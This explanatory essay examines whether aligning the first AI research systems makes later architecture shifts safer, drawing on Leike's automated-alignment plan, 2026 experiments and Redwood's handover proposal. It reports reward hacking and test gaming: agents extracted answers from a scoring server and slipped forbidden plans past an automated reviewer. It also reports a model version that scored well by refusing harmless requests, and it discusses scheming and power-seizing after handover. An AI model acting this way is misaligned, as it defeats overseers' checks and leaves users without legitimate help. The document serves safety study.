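# The argument that aligning the first AI research systems makes later architecture shifts less dangerous

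## The argument and the premises it needs

Today's most capable AI systems are language models, but nobody knows whether the most powerful future systems will be. A new design might learn differently, and the safety methods developed for language models might not work on it. A common reply in AI safety is that language models will soon do most AI research, and so will design whatever replaces them. On this view, if people can make language models trustworthy, those models can work on making their replacements trustworthy. Safety work on language models would then be useful even after they are replaced.

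### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that developers train in two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a very large body of human-made data, mostly text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Further training then shapes its behaviour. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results, so the model learns whatever behaviour earns the reward.

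An AI is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check. That last condition is most of the difficulty, because training can reward only what a person or a test can detect. A system may therefore learn to produce work that only looks good. In the worst case the system is *scheming*, which means it hides its real aims in order to gain power or avoid correction.

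Automating AI research means having AI systems write the code, run the experiments, invent the training methods and decide what to try next. Parts of this have already happened. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists AI agents that tune the low-level code on AI chips, agents that discover algorithms, and agents that run whole research projects, from idea to experiment to written paper. From here on, the *first AI researchers* are the first AI systems able to do most of the work of AI research, including designing and training new AI systems. A *successor* is an AI system that an earlier AI system largely designed or trained.

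The idea of a line of successors goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) restates it as a sequence in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Its definition covers both an AI that builds an entirely new system and one that improves its own files, so it allows the design to change partway through the sequence.

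An *architecture shift* is a move from today's language models to systems with a substantially different design or way of learning. One candidate is a system that keeps learning while people use it and gains most of its ability by updating a large memory. Another is a hybrid that joins a neural network to a symbolic program, so that much of its ability comes from explicit rules. A more radical candidate is brain-like AI, which would use a learning algorithm similar to that of the human cortex and could figure out how to do a new job on its own, much as a person does.

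No sharp line separates an architecture shift from incremental change, because a developer could replace the components of a language model one at a time until little of the original remained. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind defines the "current paradigm" very broadly, as using learning and search to turn more computation and data into ability, with better algorithms for doing so. A system that never stops learning might fit that definition and still count as an architecture shift, and some existing safety methods would probably still work on it. Google DeepMind says that if a shift left the paradigm altogether, many of its plans would no longer be appropriate and it would have to rethink its approach.

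### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument rests on these claims:

1. The first AI researchers will be close enough to today's language models for today's alignment methods to apply.
2. Those systems, and not humans or rivals, will design the later architecture.
3. If they are aligned, they can align what they build, or will recognise that they cannot and hold back.
4. They will have time to do so before someone else builds an unaligned system.

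Premise 1 requires only that language models get as far as automating research. They need not lead all the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The case for the premise is largely that language models have no serious competitor. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the current paradigm has a head start in expertise and capital, that steady progress weakens the incentive to fund anything else, and that no mature alternative shows similar promise. These are good reasons for the near future, but they are better evidence of where the money will go than of what a small team might happen to discover. The researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AI, estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that over 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

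Premise 2 combines two developments that people often list separately. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up, paradigm shifts, large collectives of AIs, and recursive improvement, in which AIs speed up the research that produces better AIs. Several of these, it adds, may run in parallel. In premise 2, the paradigm shift is part of recursive improvement, because AIs do the research that finds the new design. The premise could be partly true. AIs might run thousands of experiments for a human team that supplied the key idea, in which case the AIs' alignment would matter for only some of the work.

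Premise 3 rests on what Google DeepMind calls *bootstrapping*, in which AI systems that are already aligned design later ones and align them better than humans would. Google DeepMind says an aligned system will "try its best" at the task. Monitoring and restricted access cannot substitute for alignment. They may stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm, but they do not make it work hard on someone else's behalf, and sabotage is hard to spot in novel research.

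*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out the procedure in more detail. In their model, many copies of "Agent N" work with human researchers to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the work on Agent N+2. The hope is that each step up in ability is small enough for the current agent to manage.

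Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways this could fail. Agent N may be scheming and sabotage the research. The agents and humans may find no way to align the next system, and know it. Or they may produce a persuasive safety assessment containing errors that none of them has noticed. Premise 3 excludes sabotage with its opening words, "if they are aligned", and its clause about holding back covers the case where they know they have failed. It does not cover unnoticed errors, because a system cannot hold back from a danger it has missed.

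That gap is serious because much of alignment research is *hard-to-check work*, meaning research whose quality no test, proof or measurement can quickly settle. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do great damage and see what happens, so they have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal. Several reassuring results may also share one mistaken assumption, which would make them much weaker evidence together than they seem. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this worse, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Even if the AIs notice a problem, holding back still depends on the developer being willing to listen to them.

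The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research that an AI could match the top human experts at that research while people still supervised and evaluated its output. *Handover* is the point at which humans let AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. Premise 3 is easier to believe before handover than after it.

Premise 4 is about *lead time*, the number of months one developer is ahead of the next, which limits how long it can spend on safety without being overtaken. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, treats other AI projects as one of the dangers that the trusted AIs would have to manage while aligning their successors. The trusted AIs might also gain time, for instance by publishing alignment methods that rivals could adopt. Carlsmith is less comfortable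 about time. He regards a shortage of it as an extremely serious way to fail even after people have trustworthy AI researchers, and he has no clever answer beyond making the time.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak conclusion is that aligning the first AI research systems makes a later architecture shift less dangerous. The strong conclusion is that aligning them is enough. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* comes close to the strong conclusion. It tells an optimistic story in which people create a robustly aligned replacement for human researchers, which then resolves the remaining alignment problems. The essay presents this story as plausible rather than guaranteed.

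Some simple arithmetic brings out how far apart the two conclusions are. Let *q* be the chance that the first AI researchers or their successors carry out the shift before anyone else does, which covers premises 2 and 4. Let *s* be the chance that a shift in their hands goes safely if they are aligned, and *u* the chance that it goes safely if they are not. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that *s* is high. Aligning the first AI researchers then raises the chance of a safe shift by

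*q* × (*s* − *u*)

With the invented values *q* = 0.5, *s* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.2, the gain is 25 percentage points. Halving *q* reduces the gain to 12.5 points. So the weak conclusion can survive a partial failure of premises 2, 3 and 4, provided that the first AI researchers have some part in the shift and do better at it when aligned than when misaligned.

For the strong conclusion, what matters is the total chance of a safe shift:

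*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Here *r* is the chance that the shift goes safely if someone else handles it. If *r* is 0.4, the total is 55%, which few people would call enough. The total gets close to 100% only if *q* and *s* are both close to 1, or if rivals and human teams would also manage the shift safely. The strong conclusion therefore fails if any one of premises 2 to 4 falls moderately short.

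A series of shifts is harder to get through safely than a single one. If ten systems in a row each had an independent 95% chance of aligning the next, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time. The steps may well not be independent, however. Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "basin of good deference", a starting state good enough that each generation makes the next more aligned, wise and competent. The odds would then improve with each generation, but they would get worse if each generation found its successor harder to check.

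Premise 1 has a different role, because both formulas leave open how the first AI researchers came to be aligned. If work on today's models raises the chance that the first AI researchers are aligned by *d*, the benefit of that work for the later shift is *d* × *q* × (*s* − *u*). With *d* at 0.1 and the other values as before, that is 2.5 percentage points, which would be a large benefit from one research field. If premise 1 fails completely, *d* is close to zero, and this argument gives no reason to study language models.

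The reasoning above holds *s* and *r* fixed, which favors the argument. A better-aligned language model is also a more useful research assistant, including for people trying to build its replacement quickly. If alignment work brought the architecture shift forward by enough, everyone would have less time to prepare, and even the weak conclusion could fail.

### Objections, and the choice of what to work on

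Most objections fall into three groups. Some critics attack premise 3, arguing that delegation only hands the AIs the same unsolved, hard-to-check problem that their makers had. Others argue from path dependence that a small flaw in the first systems' aims may carry through every later generation, so the rough fit that satisfies premise 1 is not good enough. The third group concerns successors that others build, whether a human team with a new idea (against premise 2) or a careless rival that gets there sooner (against premise 4).

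What a researcher should work on over the next few years depends heavily on which of these objections is right. Some safety work is tied closely to language models. For example, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent doesn't help with a system that does not reason in text. Behavioural tests apply more widely, because people can run them on almost any AI. Theoretical work on what agents are and how their goals behave is the least tied to present systems, and aims to hold for any design.

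In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler argues for theoretical alignment work from a premise very like premise 2. He reasons that the first general systems will immediately be used to produce the second generation, and that without a general theory of alignment people "will be left in the dust". He also reports the opposing view that neglecting present systems is like studying how flammable the roof is while the kitchen burns.

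Carlsmith offers a way to put off much of the theory. Building an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. People who could build the superintelligence unaided could therefore also build the AI researcher, and would then have its help. Carlsmith takes this intermediate goal from a 2022 proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and would use AIs to do a huge amount of it to make the more conceptual kind safe to automate. He and Fowler differ mainly over *s*, that is, over how far aligned AIs could get with a theory their makers had not finished.

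The value of *q* matters as much. Someone who puts it near 0.9 has a reason to work on language models even if Fowler is right that a general theory is necessary, because the first AI researchers could help develop one. Someone who puts it near 0.1 expects a human team or a rival to find the new design, and so can expect little from the same work. A theory that held for any design would be worth much more to that person, provided it was ready in time and whoever built the new system chose to use it.

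## The laboratories' plan: AI that does alignment research, from the 2022 proposal to the 2026 experiments

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that humans can solve only a small share of all possible problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may not be among them. He proposed aiming instead for a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In software, that phrase means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike used it for an AI system that people have aligned just well enough for it to speed up alignment research. Carlsmith takes the intermediate goal from this proposal.

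The proposal is a loop:

1. Developers train an AI that can do alignment research. It need not be smarter than the best human experts.
2. They align it well enough to trust its help with that research.
3. They run many copies of it, which turns computing power into alignment research.
4. They use the results to align a more capable system, which takes over the research, and the loop starts again.

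Step 3 matters because, in Leike's view, the field had more good projects than people to carry them out. AI systems could do research faster than humans and try more things in parallel. Someone would still have to pick out the good ideas, so the proposal relies on the claim that evaluating an idea is easier than producing it. Critics doubt that this holds for alignment research. Leike replied that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they will have the same trouble with proposals that humans write. That answers only part of the worry, because someone who picks the most convincing of a million AI-written ideas is more likely to end up with a convincing but bad one than someone who reads a colleague's paper.

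Step 2 requires less than full alignment. A system that only does research does not need to act in the outside world or use the open internet. It does not need to reveal everything it knows, as long as it says something helpful often enough. But nobody has settled how much alignment is enough. Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) knew of no benchmark or checklist for deciding whether a system is ready to do alignment research.

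Leike conceded one large downside, which is that a system that speeds up alignment research may be a small step from one that speeds up AI progress even more. Most empirical alignment work consists of ordinary machine-learning tasks such as writing code and running experiments, so by the time AI can do much of it, AI may already be automating capabilities research too. Leike expected this to happen anyway, so he thought building an AI alignment researcher would not change the overall pace of AI progress.

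In 2023 Leike gave a more hopeful argument in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Far more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, so if automation helps both groups equally, the smaller one gains more. This depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If each group gains the equivalent of 10,000 extra researchers, the ratio between them goes from one in ten to nearly even. If AI multiplies everyone's output by ten, the ratio stays the same. Automated researchers also need computing power, so in practice a company's managers would largely decide how much help each group gets.

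### Why the next generation might be easier

Leike made the case for the loop most plainly in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said he had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and he thought nobody else did either. But he argued that people first need to align only "GPT-N+1", the model after the current one, which he called "substantially easier". If humans can do that, an AI as good as those humans can align the model after that.

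The name "GPT-N+1" suggests a series of similar systems, each somewhat better than the last. After an architecture shift, the new system may differ from the last in ways that matter for alignment, even if it is only slightly more capable. Leike was optimistic partly because language models understand natural language and know a great deal about people and their moral views. A few years earlier, powerful AI had seemed likely to come from agents that learned by playing games, which might have become clever without learning much about what humans care about. A later design that learned less from human writing could bring that problem back.

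Leike told AXRP that a real solution for superintelligence would look very different from today's techniques and might involve a new learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees. The first AI systems to do alignment research would work out how to align "the next iteration" of themselves and leave the more radical work to later, more capable systems. In this version of the plan, AIs might deliberately change the architecture because the new design was safer.

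The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a system that can do original alignment research has to be creative, good at planning and good at thinking about how AIs go wrong, and that this combination is itself dangerous. Leike replied that the system would not need long-term goals of its own, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and then combine the results. Filan noted that this is hard to reconcile with Leike's hope of automating 99% or more of the work, since much of the difficulty of alignment research is in working out which tasks are worth doing.

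### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted the plan in mid-2023, when it announced the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, including chips on order. This was a large amount for alignment research at the time, but it would become a much smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more.

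Under Leike's schedule, the team would know within two years which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, mostly finish building that researcher within three years, and spend the final year using it. The team had already tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on alignment research tasks, and Leike said it was not smart enough to be of much use.

The team's best-known experiment concerned *weak-to-strong generalisation*. People who supervise a superintelligence would be in the position of a weak teacher who marks the work of a much stronger student. No such student existed, so the researchers used two language models instead. A small model labelled a set of examples, with plenty of mistakes, and a much larger model trained on those labels. If the larger model learned to copy its teacher, mistakes included, it would end up no better than the teacher. If the labels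 brought out what it already knew about the task, it would do better. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's accuracy. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not reduce the student's accuracy.

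The team published its results in December 2023. A GPT-4-level student trained by a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. To get this result, the team had to change the training to favor the student's own confident answers over the teacher's. The results were much weaker for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

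Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team before its deadline. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which produced the main tests of the plan in 2026.

### A first test: AI agents on the weak-to-strong problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. They ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in an isolated workspace with a vague suggestion of where to start. The agents could propose ideas, write code, train models and share findings with one another. They could also submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score. The teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat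 answers people had preferred.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, starts by having the untrained student label each example several times, with the prompt worded differently each time. It then estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, for instance when the teacher's confidence is low or the student confidently gives a different label. It uses both models' labels to calculate a corrected set, trains the student on that set, and repeats the process with the improved student. This is competent and fairly inventive research that a human researcher could follow and check.

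The agents' lead over the humans should be discounted somewhat, because the humans were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also got unlimited feedback from the same test that produced the final score, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test. Results on other tasks are a better check. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code.

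The researchers then tried one method at full scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as the label-correcting one described above, which depended on the student having clear opinions of its own. On the production data, Sonnet 4's opinions were too faint to help. The researchers suspect that they asked for those opinions in too simple a way, and they tried only this one method. Still, they concluded that the agents tend to find methods that exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are working with.

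The agents also cheated. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, though they were supposed to learn from the teacher's labels. Some worked out correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they knew about. More worryingly, some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder test questions meant to expose shortcuts.

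This problem is especially important to the plan because a general method for learning from a weaker supervisor would let people use unreliable human judgments to train AIs to judge hard-to-check work. The loop could then extend beyond tasks with a score. The agents did not find a general method, as the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 shows, but they made fast progress on a small version of this problem.

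### A second test: ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from a single problem to ten familiar kinds of bad behaviour, all of which already had public benchmarks. The researchers paired each behaviour with a small language model that had plenty of room to improve, and had agents look for a training method that would fix the behaviour.

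For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first wrote a survey of existing research. Each of the five then read the survey, searched the web, looked at what the other four had tried and chose a method. It had to write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. If a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and an evaluator returned the scores.

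The agents could use almost any training technique, and any data they built themselves or found in permitted public sources. They could not see the benchmark questions or train the small model on text from Claude or any other stronger model. The restriction on training text matters for the larger argument because nobody will have a stronger, already aligned model to copy when the target is the most capable system in the world.

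The researchers measured progress as *safety headroom closed*. For one benchmark, where a perfect score is 1, this is

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its headroom. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* results. If a method left any one benchmark no better than before, its overall score was zero, so an agent could not score well overall by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

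The agents improved on all ten faults, though by very different amounts. The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best score for each:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
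| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% |
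| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The small model would state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it if the user offered a tip for a different answer. The winning method for deception trained the model to give its plain answer in both situations. To stop it from simply learning to contradict people, the agent added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model's answers had to depend on whether the statement was true.

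For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. The researchers then used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst moment from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better in almost every case.

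The audit also shows that the percentages are hard to interpret. The audit score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, so that problem was nearly fixed. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, a level at which the model still deceives people, even though the method had closed more of the benchmark headroom for deception than for prompt injection.

All ten winning methods also lowered the model's scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check caught a drop in these scores only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The revised paper therefore says that the methods "largely" preserve capability, a qualifier the first version lacked. The new title also drops the word "reliably".

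### How much of the work the humans did

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, allowing up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human method closed 10% of the headroom and the agents' best closed 67%. On average, the agents overtook the best human method after 6.4 hours.

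This evidence is weaker than it sounds, as the researchers acknowledge, because the humans submitted a plan and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. A more telling result is that the agents did no better when they started from a human's idea than when they chose their own direction. Human guidance on method seems to add little within a well-defined problem of this kind. The agents also cost about $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour that the researchers paid their human participants, so they can be worth using even if their individual ideas are no better.

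One team of agents received scores from only a single prompt-injection benchmark. It achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark but just 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. The agents had optimised what the researchers measured without fixing the underlying fault.

A larger run shows the same thing. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring version scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and set up a check in advance, which rejected that version. Without the check, the agents' best answer would have been a model that was safe mainly because it was unhelpful. Humans therefore contributed a good deal of the alignment in these experiments by knowing what could go wrong.

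The researchers found less cheating than in the weak-to-strong study, with 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26, an agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer (some cases involved more than one trick). None of these became a winning method. However, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also made the final judgment on each suspected case, so the judge may have shared their blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues warned about such correlated mistakes.

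### A model that aligned a slightly stronger one

In most of this work, a strong AI experimented on much weaker ones, but Premise 3 requires an AI to align a successor more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues made one early attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by a standard index (158 against 156). That version had been through some initial training with alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment process.

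In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the unfinished model's audit score and a perfect score. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, which had gone through full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is the closest anyone has come so far to demonstrating the loop, and the result is striking for so little data. However, it is a single run with a very small step up in ability. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not invent new training methods. It had also been optimising against the same audit that measured its success, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would normally want to do.

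### What the experiments show about premise 3

The 2026 experiments make it more believable that aligned AI researchers can align what they build (the first half of premise 3), but only in cases where people already know the fault, can measure it and are working with a familiar type of system. Before 2026 there was much less reason to think AIs could do even this without close human direction.

No test had an AI align a system of a different design. Every target was a language model, either a small one that anyone can download or one of Anthropic's own, and the targets differed mainly in size and maker. A method for addressing power seeking that agents developed on a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, but the label-correcting method failed on Claude Sonnet 4. If methods sometimes fail to transfer between language models, they will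 probably fail more often across an architecture shift.

That would matter less if AIs could repeat the whole search on the new system. Some of the tools should still work, since a benchmark for deception can test any system that answers questions. But the agents relied heavily on what people already knew about language models. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach. When the researchers removed the literature survey, the best score on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once, so chance could explain the difference. A new architecture would have no such literature, though AIs that had designed it would presumably understand it better than anyone else.

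New kinds of failure are harder to address, because the agents needed a benchmark to work on. Chen and colleagues list this problem among the main dangers of the approach, and suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations. This is sensible for language models that change gradually, but the predictions would be least reliable when the next system was unlike the earlier ones.

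The results also give very little evidence about *s* − *u*, the difference that the researchers' own alignment makes to the safety of a shift. Nobody repeated the experiments with deliberately misaligned agents to see whether they did worse. They might have done just as well, because success was measured by a benchmark and the agents had little room to pass off bad work as good. This makes the tasks relatively safe to automate, but a poor test of whether alignment matters. The difference should be largest in hard-to-check work, which neither study tried to automate.

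Leike acknowledged in January 2026, as Transformer reports, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman. The second half of premise 3, about recognising failure and holding back, has not been tested even under these easier conditions. In both studies, humans chose the faults and set the pass marks. The agents stopped when their time ran out or their scores levelled off, and no agent had to decide whether the model it had trained was safe enough to build on.

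## Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal: hand over to AIs that will improve their successors' alignment

After handover, AIs would decide which flaws to fix and when a model was good enough to build on. Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs is the most developed account of how that could go well. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the first AIs in charge to have flaws, but hope these AIs will be good enough to repair many of them and then build better successors.

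### What humans would hand over

The AIs would build and align their successors, make the strategic decisions, and manage outside dangers, such as terrorists misusing AI or another company losing control of its own systems. Humans would still make the decisions that depend mostly on values, such as how to govern Earth in the long run.

For humans to keep those decisions, the AIs must be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let the people in charge correct, retrain or shut them down. Greenblatt and Stastny add that the AIs should be honest with those people and protect them from manipulation, including by later AIs. They consider the alternative of an AI that directly pursues whatever is good for humanity riskier, partly because people would give up the chance to change course.

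The handover could be gradual. For example, if the AIs were already good at research but poor at strategy, humans might keep making strategic decisions for a while. Once the handover is complete, though, the only real safeguard is the AIs' own alignment. If the AIs were secretly seeking power, people probably could not stop them.

Greenblatt and Stastny say that handing over in a rush poses huge risks, and they would much rather buy more time. Their advice is for a developer that can't, perhaps because a less careful company is a few months behind. They think handover is probably that developer's best remaining option.

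### Why they would do it early

Greenblatt and Stastny recommend handing over to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum ability the work requires, even though waiting for smarter AIs may seem safer. They put that minimum at roughly the level of top human experts.

Their main reason is that a more capable AI is more likely to be scheming and better at hiding it. A less capable AI is also easier to oversee on any given task, so people have a better chance of training it to make a real effort at work they cannot fully check. And it would do less harm if someone stole it before handover.

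The obvious drawback is lost speed. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that AIs as able as top experts would already be fast, since they might run more than 30 times faster than people. If people need four months to prepare for a safe handover, and the AIs then do work that would take humans 20 months, the whole process takes five months at 20 times human speed. At 500 times human speed, it still takes just over four months, because the preparation takes just as long. The AIs could also decide later to build something smarter, after thinking about it for what would be years of human time.

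Greenblatt and Stastny worry that companies will instead keep making AI more capable, with safety as an excuse, and put off handover because it sounds frightening. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises a later plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who expect that many companies will never deliberately decide to hand over, and that humans there will simply become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing. The plan is to stop increasing general ability once AIs reach the minimum level, spend most of the remaining lead time making them trustworthy, and leave the rest for the AIs to use after handover.

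Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AIs can be fit for handover without learning as efficiently as top human experts, but they aren't confident. A top expert can learn a new field from fairly little data, while language models generally need far more. If handover does require such efficient learning, the AIs capable of it could study much more data than any person and might quickly become superhuman at most things. People would then be unable to hand over to AIs of only modest ability. The first AIs fit for handover might also be the product of an architecture shift. That would weaken premise 1, because today's alignment methods might not work on the systems that people most needed to trust.

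### What the proposal takes for granted

Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that the first AIs are not scheming, and that people have established this by some other means. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the training data, and that the AIs do not behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. Under these assumptions, developers can learn a good deal from watching an AI's behavior.

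These are large assumptions. For a careful developer with months of lead time, Greenblatt and Stastny think scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk. On the default path, they attribute somewhat more of the risk to AIs that aren't scheming but lack the alignment, wisdom or skill for the job. The essay is mainly about this second kind of failure, so it covers the case where the opening condition of premise 3, "if they are aligned", is roughly met.

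### From a basin of corrigibility to a basin of good deference

A ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to the same resting place a *basin of attraction*. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) applies this idea to AI.

Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers an agent whose goals are slightly wrong. It will want any agent it builds to share those goals, so the error persists, and may grow if the copying is imperfect. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to share its overseer's preferences. It may be wrong about some of those preferences, but even a rough idea of the overseer is enough for it to know that the overseer would want fewer such mistakes. It therefore helps people correct it, and its successor starts out closer to what they want.

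Christiano is responding to a pessimistic view that AI development resembles a walk along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. He compares it instead to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes steer a walker back to the path. The slopes can do this only if the AIs don't "jump to a completely different part of the landscape", and an architecture shift might be such a jump.

An AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with its overseer would have a reason to resist if their goals differed even slightly. Christiano instead wants an AI that accepts correction because the overseer wants it to. He thinks an AI could learn this fairly easily, because predicting that people do not want to be lied to takes much less insight than predicting everything they value. He admits that some small changes to an AI would still lead it away from alignment, and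 that his argument is not at all formal. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) takes up the separate question of whether an AI aimed directly at human values would also correct itself.

Greenblatt and Stastny define an AI as being in the *basin of good deference* if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it creates are more so, without any of them seizing power or causing a catastrophe. Corrigibility alone is not enough, because a corrigible but foolish AI might report every fault it noticed and still, in good faith, build a disastrous successor.

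The process is Leike's loop with the AIs in charge. Each generation also studies its own weaknesses and fixes the ones it can, asking humans for help where useful. It then decides when a more capable successor is safe enough to build.

For example, the first AIs might stay reliable over a project that would take humans several years, but drift from their goals over a longer one. They could use that reliable period to learn how to stay aligned for decades. Or their guidelines might forbid manipulation without defining it for a speaker far more persuasive than any human. The AIs would have to extend the rule sensibly and ask people about the hard cases. They would also have to keep checking whether handover was going well, and bring humans back into the work if that seemed better than the alternatives. Their task therefore includes recognising failure and holding back, which is the second half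 of premise 3.

A made-up example shows how a basin could work. Suppose a score measures how flawed an AI is. Each generation removes 40% of the flaws it inherits, but its new abilities add 4 points. An AI that starts at 20 points has a successor at 16, whose own successor is at 13.6, and the score eventually settles near 10. Suppose also that an AI above 30 points is too flawed to make the repairs. The edge of the basin is then at 30, because every AI that starts below 30 leads to successors near 10. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a single score is surely too simple, but the basin exists only if repairs remove more flaws than new abilities add over some range of scores.

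### What the AIs need besides good intentions

An AI in the basin would need good judgement about questions on which it gets little feedback, such as whether a reassuring experiment on a small model is good evidence about a large one. It would also need to do competent alignment research that is hard to check, where results can look right and still be wrong.

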